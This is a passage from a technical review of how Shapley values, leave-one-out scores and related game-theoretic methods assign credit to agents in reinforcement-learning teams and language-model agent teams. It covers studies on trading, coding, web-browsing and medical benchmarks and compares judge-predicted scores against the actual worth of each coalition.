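| All six orders | 8 | 17 | 5 |
| Digger always first | 15 | 6 | 9 |

The digger falls from first place to last because the others now get the credit for everything they achieve with its help. It is no less important to the team, which always needs it. Removing unrealistic coalitions can therefore introduce a new bias, and Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to the analyst's prior knowledge a serious limitation.

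*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* instead builds the game from an actual run. It traces each valuable part of the output to the smallest sets of agents whose contributions were enough to support it. A coalition gets credit for that part if it contains at least one of these sets. This avoids running unusual teams, but it can't show whether another agent would have done a missing agent's work.

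*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* responds in part to criticisms by Kumar and colleagues. It agrees that the game-theoretic axioms are a poor guide to how an explanation method behaves in practice, but it keeps such methods and breaks each one down into three choices: which behaviour to explain, how to remove inputs, and how to combine the results. It then works out which choices guarantee properties that users can state in terms of the model itself. Once someone has decided what an explanation is for, this makes it easier to choose a method.

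### A high value is not advice

Coaches and engineers often want to know what to improve, but they can't learn that from a high value. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)². If x varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the input has a Shapley value of 2. That output is already the maximum, and raising x to 2 would lower it to 1, though the person might conclude from the Shapley value that a higher x would be even better.

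Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez warn that changes based on the values may not help, and an example from Arena confirms this. When the Smart team faces an idle enemy, the priest's health has a value of 33.33 and the warrior's attack power has a value of 1.11. Doubling the priest's health would achieve nothing because the enemy never attacks, but doubling the warrior's attack power would halve the time to victory from 30 rounds to 15 and raise the score by 3.33. The values measure the effect of having an attribute rather than lacking it, whereas an engineer needs to know the effect of increasing it from its present amount.

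The solution is to change what presence and absence mean, so that each player is a possible upgrade and a coalition's worth is the gain from making all the upgrades in it. The priest's extra health then gets a value of 0 and the warrior's extra attack power gets 3.33. In the blame game of Triantafyllou and colleagues, each upgrade is a switch to the best policy. This makes it a better guide to improvement than the usual importance game, but the analyst has to find those best policies first, which may be as hard as training a better team.

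Readers can easily miss this distinction. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP values represent but still used them to decide whether a model was ready to deploy.

### Influence without a team score

All these games need a team score. In *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025) ask what we can learn from the agents' policies alone. Their Intended Cooperation Values measure how each agent's actions affect the other agents' decisions, without using rewards.

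At each moment, the method takes the actions that all the agents have chosen and applies them one at a time, in random order. When agent i's action takes effect, the method looks at the agents whose actions are still to come and checks how much more certain their policies have become. The credit is

certainty of the later agents after i's action − their certainty before it,

averaged over time and over all orders in which i is not last. An agent's certainty is the logarithm of its number of possible actions minus the entropy of its policy, a standard measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. If a teammate was equally likely to choose any of four actions and is now equally likely to choose either of two, its certainty has risen by one bit.

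Selmonaj and colleagues illustrate this with two agents in a maze. One steps on a key that unlocks a shorter path, and the other's policy then strongly favours that path. The first agent gets credit for its help even if the other has already committed to a different move. Selmonaj and colleagues also use the same procedure to measure whether agents would act alike in each other's positions.

The method was tested in three environments, and its results were compared with value functions, which estimate future rewards. In a foraging task, three agents had to surround an apple and pick it up together. When one moved into place below the apple, the others became more certain about what to do and their expected rewards rose. Over 500 episodes, agents generally helped their teammates by making them more certain.

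The results were less clear in a game of tag, where the prey becomes more certain about which way to run as a predator approaches, but its expected reward falls. In simulated football, the measures only sometimes followed the expected reward. Selmonaj and colleagues accept that greater certainty can be good or bad, and recommend using knowledge of the task to interpret it.

The method replaces the team score with a measure of certainty, so the analyst still has to decide what counts as a contribution. Rewards also still play a part, because they shaped the policies during training and the researchers used reward estimates to check whether the influence was helpful. The credits don't split a single total among the agents, since each agent's action is judged by its effect on a different group of later agents.

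The method has a problem similar to that of unrealistic coalitions. In the football tests, all the players move at once, so the method reconstructs in-between states by combining some players' new positions with other players' old ones. The match may never have passed through these states, and the policies may respond to them in ways that would not occur in play.

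## Teams of language-model agents, 2025 and 2026

Many teams of software agents now consist of large language models. Each agent is a model with a written prompt that gives it a role, and it often has its own tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The agents work together by sending each other text. Some teams have an orchestrator, an agent that splits up the task, assigns the parts to the other agents (the workers) and writes the final answer from their reports.

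Teams of language-model agents usually have a score, such as the share of tasks they complete. An agent's absence is harder to define than a robot's in a simulator. A robot can stand still while the others carry on, but a team without its orchestrator may not run at all, because no worker receives a task. If a different agent is missing, the others may wait indefinitely for its report.

### A zero for teams that cannot run

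In *HiveMind*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) deal with this problem by assigning a worth of zero to every coalition that can't run. Their seven agents trade a single stock. Three analysts study the news, the share price and the company's accounts. Three more agents turn the analysts' reports into an optimistic, a pessimistic and a neutral outlook, and a trader decides what to do. A coalition's worth is its Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of the returns.

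A coalition can run only if it includes the trader, at least one analyst and at least one outlook agent to connect them, which leaves 49 of the 128 coalitions. Xia and colleagues also reuse outputs, because an analyst writes the same report whoever else is present and an outlook agent's text depends only on which analysts are present. The calculation therefore takes 73 calls (3 to analysts, 21 to outlook agents and 49 to the trader) instead of the 448 needed to run every agent in every coalition.

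Because coalitions that cannot run score zero, an agent's credit depends both on how well it does its job and on whether the team can run without it. Suppose all 49 working coalitions have the same Sharpe ratio, so that no agent does its job better than any other. The trader gets the credit whenever it joins after at least one analyst and one outlook agent. This happens in 9/14 of the possible orders, so the trader gets 64% of the total and the other six agents get about 6% each.

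A team that loses money has a negative Sharpe ratio, so zero is not the worst possible score. If the common ratio in this example is negative, the trader gets 64% of it and has the lowest value. *HiveMind* rewrites the prompt of the agent with the lowest value, so it would pick the trader whenever the market made the ratio negative and never when the ratio was positive, although the agents' skills are the same in both cases.

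Xia and colleagues tested the system on four technology stocks over two periods of about three months, during which it could rewrite a prompt every five trading days. In all eight cases, it earned a higher return than the same team with fixed prompts. For Meta's shares in late 2024, for example, it returned 13.72%, compared with 4.44% for the fixed-prompt team. But the other strategies in the test never rewrote a prompt, so we can't tell whether rewriting a randomly chosen agent's prompt would have worked just as well.

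Another option is to replace the absent agent with a stand-in so that the team can keep running. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose replaying the original conversation until the absent agent's first turn, then substituting a baseline, which could be an agent that does nothing or a frozen reference model. They have not tested this. They state that the agents' credits add up to the team's score, but if frozen models score 0.6 by themselves and the full team scores 0.85, the credits add up only to the difference, 0.25.

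### Scoring a change instead of an absence

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) contrasts a coalition's worth in game theory, which is what the coalition can guarantee, with its worth in reinforcement learning, which is the return when a default replaces everyone else. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang, Lin and Lee let the analyst choose any change to an agent, including removal. Their coalition S is the set of agents the analyst has changed, and v(S) is the team's average score after those changes.

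The empty coalition is therefore the intact team, and its score is usually well above zero. The Shapley values add up to

v(N) − v(∅) = score with every agent changed − score of the intact team.

A positive value means the change helps, so useful agents have negative values when the change is removal. The rescue team saves 30 people when intact and nobody when all three robots are gone, so the values sum to −30, with −8 for the scout, −17 for the digger and −5 for the carrier. These are their usual Shapley values with the signs reversed, because the formula gives the same weight to removing a set of robots as to adding it. The leave-one-out scores are −18, −30 and −12.

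Lu and colleagues compare four changes:

- Removal: the team runs without the agent.
- Judged removal: another language model reads the record of the intact team's work and predicts whether the team would have succeeded without the agent.
- Another model: the agent keeps its role, prompt and tools but runs on GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-5.4.
- A better prompt: an automatic optimiser rewrites the agent's instructions, using 100 practice tasks.

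They tried these changes on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | Make an item in a game based on Minecraft | Recipe scout, inventory mover, smelter, crafter, validator |
| WorkBench | Carry out office requests with 26 software tools | Calendar, project and analytics specialists, and two identical agents for customer records and email |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Answer hard questions from about 100,000 documents | One agent that lists possible answers, two that check facts, one that writes the answer |
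| LiveCodeBench | Solve programming-contest problems | Planner, coder, tester, reviewer |

Each set of workers ran in four communication structures. In the *independent* structure, every worker tries the whole task alone, and the team succeeds if any of them does. In the *decentralised* structure, the workers share their findings after each round. The *centralised* structure adds an orchestrator, and the workers communicate only with it. The *hybrid* structure also has an orchestrator but lets the workers share findings directly. Teams therefore had between four and six agents, few enough to run every coalition. Lu and colleagues calculated the values from 100 tasks per benchmark, with three runs each, and tested recommendations based on them on 200 other tasks.

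### How well a judge predicts removal

For PlanCraft, asking a judge to predict the result for every coalition cost about $7 per communication structure, while running the coalitions cost about $264. But the judges were wrong about 30% to 52% of the individual cases, usually because they predicted success for a team that failed.

Lu and colleagues also compared predicted and actual worths using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as good as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. In centralised PlanCraft teams, all four judges had an R² below −11. GPT-5.4 did worst, with −39, and the smaller GPT-5-mini did better than GPT-5.4 in all four team structures. Detailed scoring rubrics, self-criticism and majority votes didn't reliably help.

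The same judges often put the coalitions in roughly the right order. In centralised PlanCraft teams, the rank correlation between their estimates and the actual worths was between 0.67 and 0.80, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But the size of their errors varied between coalitions, so the errors don't cancel out when we subtract one worth from another. On LiveCodeBench, for example, a team without its coder can't submit a program and always scores zero, yet the judges gave such teams a substantial chance of success if the agents had communicated.

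One likely reason is that the judge reads messages from agents that the absent agent had already helped, so it would have to work out what they would have written without that help. When the LiveCodeBench agents worked independently, the judges didn't have to do this, and their R² was between 0.79 and 0.96. On BrowseComp-Plus, the judges did poorly even when the agents worked independently. Those teams almost always failed, but the judges predicted success rates of 20% to 50% and tended to rank the coalitions in the wrong order.

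### The same agents under different changes

Lu and colleagues measure how evenly importance is spread across the agents by the normalised entropy of their values, ignoring signs. The entropy is 1 if all the values are the same size and 0 if a single agent has all the importance. For the rescue team, whose values are 8, 17 and 5, it is 0.89. The results for PlanCraft were as follows.

| Change | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
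|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Judged removal | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Another model | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| A better prompt | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

In a team with an orchestrator, removing agents concentrates importance in a few of them, while changing their models or prompts spreads it out. The team's structure explains much of this. Suppose any one of five workers could do the task, but only with an orchestrator. If the agents join in random order, the orchestrator gets the credit unless it joins first, so its Shapley value is 5/6 of the score, even though it has no tools and can't do the task itself. Each worker gets 1/30, and the entropy is 0.40.

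The number of workers also affects the result. Lu and colleagues calculated Owen values with the orchestrator in one group and all the workers in another. In the example, this gives the orchestrator 1/2 and each worker 1/10, because the workers count as one group when the credit is first divided. In the centralised PlanCraft team, the entropy for removal rose from 0.58 to 0.70.

The same agent can score very differently depending on whether it is removed, run on another model or given a better prompt. Removing the orchestrator lowered the Shapley average of success by 0.16 to 0.34 in every centralised and hybrid team, while switching it to GPT-OSS-120B changed success by between −0.04 and +0.03. These teams needed an orchestrator, but which of the two models it ran on made little difference. The coder on LiveCodeBench had removal values of −0.62 and −0.64 in the two structures without an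 orchestrator, but a better prompt added only 0.02 to 0.03 because the coder was already doing its job about as well as a prompt could make it.

Removing an agent had a negative value in 91% of cases and a positive value of at most 0.017 in the rest. Switching to another model had a positive value in 46% of cases, and using a better prompt did in 61%.

In a further test on PlanCraft, Lu and colleagues found that the ranking of the agents depended on which model was substituted, especially among agents with low values. The agents originally ran on Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, and the five substitutes had between 3 and 32 billion parameters. The smallest took almost no useful actions, so switching to it was much like removing the agent. Among the larger substitutes, more parameters didn't reliably mean better results.

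*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* finds that, in teams with several roles, some agents added little of the content in the final answer, yet the whole team failed when the researchers fed false information into those agents' work. Such agents score low when measured by content and high when measured by damage. Which score to use depends on whether the developer wants to share credit or prevent failures.

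### Leave-one-out against the Shapley value

A leave-one-out score would be a convenient substitute for the Shapley value because it needs only one run per agent and one of the intact team. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, the two often ranked agents similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.82 for removal, 0.77 for better prompts, 0.70 for judged removal and about 0.65 for another model.

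Computing the leave-one-out scores took between 2.2 and 11.9 times fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) than computing the Shapley values. With six agents, the leave-one-out scores need 7 team runs and the Shapley values need 64, about nine times as many. The token saving is less than ninefold when agents are removed, because many of the extra runs involve small teams, which produce less text. It can be more than ninefold when agents are replaced with another model, because GPT-OSS-120B tended to use more tokens than the model it replaced.

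Shapley values and leave-one-out scores agreed most when the team had one indispensable agent. When Lu and colleagues recalculated the Shapley values with that agent always present, the correlation among the other agents fell by 0.11 on average. This is because an indispensable agent makes the others' Shapley values more like their leave-one-out scores. In a team with an orchestrator and five workers, a worker can contribute only if it joins after the orchestrator, which happens in half of the possible orders. It joins last in a sixth of the orders, and its contribution is then its leave-one-out score. That score therefore applies in a third of the orders in which the worker can contribute. If the orchestrator is always present, only the five workers join in random order, and this share falls to a fifth.

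Redundant agents have the opposite effect. WorkBench has two identical agents for customer records and email, and adding the second gains the team nothing, as with the rescue team's spare digger. In the decentralised team, most leave-one-out scores were close to zero, and their rank correlation with the Shapley values was only 0.10, compared with 0.50 in the independent team.

Lu and colleagues argue that these disagreements matter little in practice. They changed the agents one by one in the order of each ranking and averaged the team's success over all the steps. The average was typically 0.38, and it was only 0.004 lower for leave-one-out rankings than for Shapley rankings. The test isn't very sensitive, because with five agents the average covers six versions of the team, and two of them (no agent changed and every agent changed) are the same for any ranking. But the result held with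 other language models, where the gap was 0.005 and the two methods agreed on the top agent in 39 of 47 cases.

The Owen and Myerson values usually ranked agents much as the Shapley value did. The Myerson value is a little awkward here because the formula in *Agents that Matter* uses the links between the agents that have changed. Two workers in a centralised team have no direct link, so the effect of changing both would be the sum of their separate effects. If they duplicate each other, removing either one alone does no harm, so by this formula removing both would be harmless too. In centralised teams, the reported Myerson and Shapley values for removal have exactly the same entropy on every benchmark, so the calculation for removal probably used the links between the agents that remained.

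Other studies are less favourable to leave-one-out scores. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, three agents worked separately on parts of 50 medical questions, and the researchers calculated exact Shapley values by running every coalition. The leave-one-out ranking matched the exact ranking with a Kendall's tau of 0.575, where 1 means that both rankings put every pair of agents in the same order. The paper's own method, which traces the content of a single run, reached 0.814. Redundancy is again a likely cause of the lower leave-one-out figure, since two agents can both supply what earns a point.

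Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, use leave-one-out scores on a much larger scale. They define a model's "compositional strength" as its Shapley value in a team and estimate it by leaving the model out. They tested whether models that do well alone also contribute more to a team, using five pools of models, twelve ways of combining them and twelve datasets. They grouped the results by pool and type of combination, and found no significant relationship in 12 of the 15 groups and a weak one in the other three.

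This result depends partly on the estimate. With three models, the Shapley value is

(solo score + average gain from joining one other model + leave-one-out score) / 3,

where the solo score counts from the worth of the empty team. Feng and colleagues compared the solo score with the leave-one-out score, which come from opposite ends of this sum. The Shapley value contains both, so it would probably follow the solo score more closely. Their finding is still useful to someone deciding which model to drop from a finished team. It says less about how the models would do in smaller teams.

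### Leave-one-out scores in training

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method for training a planner and its workers to use tools together. The paper describes its credits as based on Shapley values and gives the full formula. For each worker, however, it then uses a single comparison:

credit = result of the run − result with this worker's part masked out.

This is a leave-one-out score for one run. A result is either 1 or 0, so a worker's credit can only be 1, 0 or −1. The planner is never removed. Its credit is the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero, multiplied by a constant. This avoids running a team without a planner, but a bad plan can never earn negative credit.

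In SHARP, if two workers find the same fact and either would have been enough, both workers and the planner get a credit of 0, even though the plan succeeded. SHARP also rewards every agent for a correct final answer and for valid tool calls, so the team still learns something from the run. Across four benchmarks, SHARP scored 32.6 on average, compared with 30.8 for a method that uses the same underlying model but gives all agents the same reward. Because SHARP also rewards tool use, this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the credits.

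Feng and colleagues show that leave-one-out training can sometimes do without the removal altogether. They train one model in a team whose other members stay fixed, and would like to reward it with R − b, where R is the team's score on a question and b is the score the others would get without it. The training algorithm makes several attempts at each question and compares each one with their average. Since b is the same for every attempt, it cancels out:

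(R − b) − average of (R − b) = R − average of R.

Rewarding the model with the team's score therefore has the same effect as rewarding it with its own contribution, so training doesn't require running the team without the model. The method produced the best team member in 21 of 24 tests. But b, the team's score without the model, cancels out only in training, so measuring the model's contribution still requires finding b.

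### Choosing which agent to improve

*HiveMind* chooses which agent's prompt to rewrite by measuring how the team performs when agents are removed. Lu and colleagues compared this with scoring each agent by the effect of giving it a better prompt. When each method chose one agent, the teams succeeded in 44.2% of tasks with the removal-based ranking, 48.0% with leave-one-out scores for better prompts, and 49.1% with Shapley values for better prompts. On WorkBench, choosing by leave-one-out scores for better prompts raised success by 11 percentage points, compared with 4 for the removal-based ranking.

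Removal is a poor guide here because an indispensable agent, such as the coder on LiveCodeBench, may have little room to improve. Computing leave-one-out scores for better prompts also used 12% fewer tokens than the removal-based ranking and 79% fewer than the Shapley values for better prompts.

A drawback of these scores is that the analyst needs a better prompt before measuring its effect, so Lu and colleagues optimised all the agents' prompts before ranking them. *HiveMind* picks an agent first and rewrites only that agent's prompt. Selecting among the finished prompts can still be worthwhile, because using every new prompt isn't always best. On PlanCraft, the team succeeded in 44.2% of tasks with three new prompts and 41.5% with all of them, and it used a quarter fewer tokens with three.

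Removal scores are the right scores for deciding which agent to remove. Removing the agent whose removal looked most promising raised success on WorkBench by 3.5 percentage points and cut token use by 26.5%. This can happen even though the Shapley values for removal were nearly all negative, because those values average over small teams, where almost any agent is useful, and the full team can still have one agent too many. On BrowseComp-Plus, removing even one agent made the results worse.

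### Accuracy and ethics in a medical team

Lu and colleagues also compared two scores for MDTeamGPT, a team in which language models play a triage doctor, specialists, a lead physician and reviewers. The scores were the team's accuracy on 100 medical exam questions and its performance on 200 questions about medical ethics. To change an agent, they ran it on Qwen 3.5 27B instead of GPT-5-mini.

The agents ranked in nearly opposite orders on accuracy and ethics. Changing the specialists' model slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest gain of any agent. Changing the safety reviewer's model instead lowered both scores, accuracy by 0.01 and ethics by 0.08.

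Lu and colleagues then changed the model used by the three agents that seemed to hold back the ethics score while adding little accuracy: the specialists, the triage doctor and a reviewer that checks the reasoning. The ethics score rose by 4 percentage points, and accuracy stayed the same. Removing agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points at the same depth, so the roles were useful even though the original model did not suit them.

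The exact rankings are somewhat uncertain, because a difference of 0.01 in accuracy amounts to one exam question out of 100, and chance could easily reorder agents that close. The change to three agents is better evidence because it tests the advice directly.

### The most important agent and the most used one

*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which counting how often the team uses each agent would be a misleading way to measure its importance. Four versions of the Qwen3 model, with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, compete for search and coding tasks. Each submits a short plan as its bid, and all four grade the plans. Cheaper agents that are losing can then revise their plans using a shared memory of past auctions. The system picks the plan with the best balance of estimated quality and cost, and only the winner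 carries out the task.

A coalition's worth is the system's accuracy when only the coalition's members can bid, grade plans and use the memory. In a version without the memory, the largest agent had the highest Shapley value at every level of difficulty, although it didn't always carry out the most tasks. Alazraki and colleagues attribute its high value to its grading, which a count of completed tasks would leave out.

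The gap is even larger for the smallest agent, which carried out only about 5% of the coding tasks but whose share of the total value ranged from 9% on the hardest tasks to 26% on the easiest. Alazraki and colleagues again point to grading and memory, but there is a simpler explanation for the easy tasks, on which the smallest agent working alone does about 92% as well as the largest. If a coalition were worth only its best member's solo score, the game would work like the one for aircraft sharing a runway, and the smallest agent would get a quarter of 92%, or 23%. Its reported share without the memory is 23.2%. Most of this value may therefore come from coalitions without a better agent, which never occur when all four agents are bidding.

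A coalition's worth in this game is its accuracy alone, so the values don't reflect that the largest agent costs about seven times as much per token as the smallest. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) subtracts the cost of running the agents from each coalition's worth before calculating Shapley values. If a coalition's cost is the sum of its agents' costs, each agent gets its ordinary value minus its own cost, because the Shapley value is additive. An agent that improves the team's answers can then have a negative value if it costs more than the improvement is worth. The paper proposes predicting these values before a task begins and using them to decide which agents to call.
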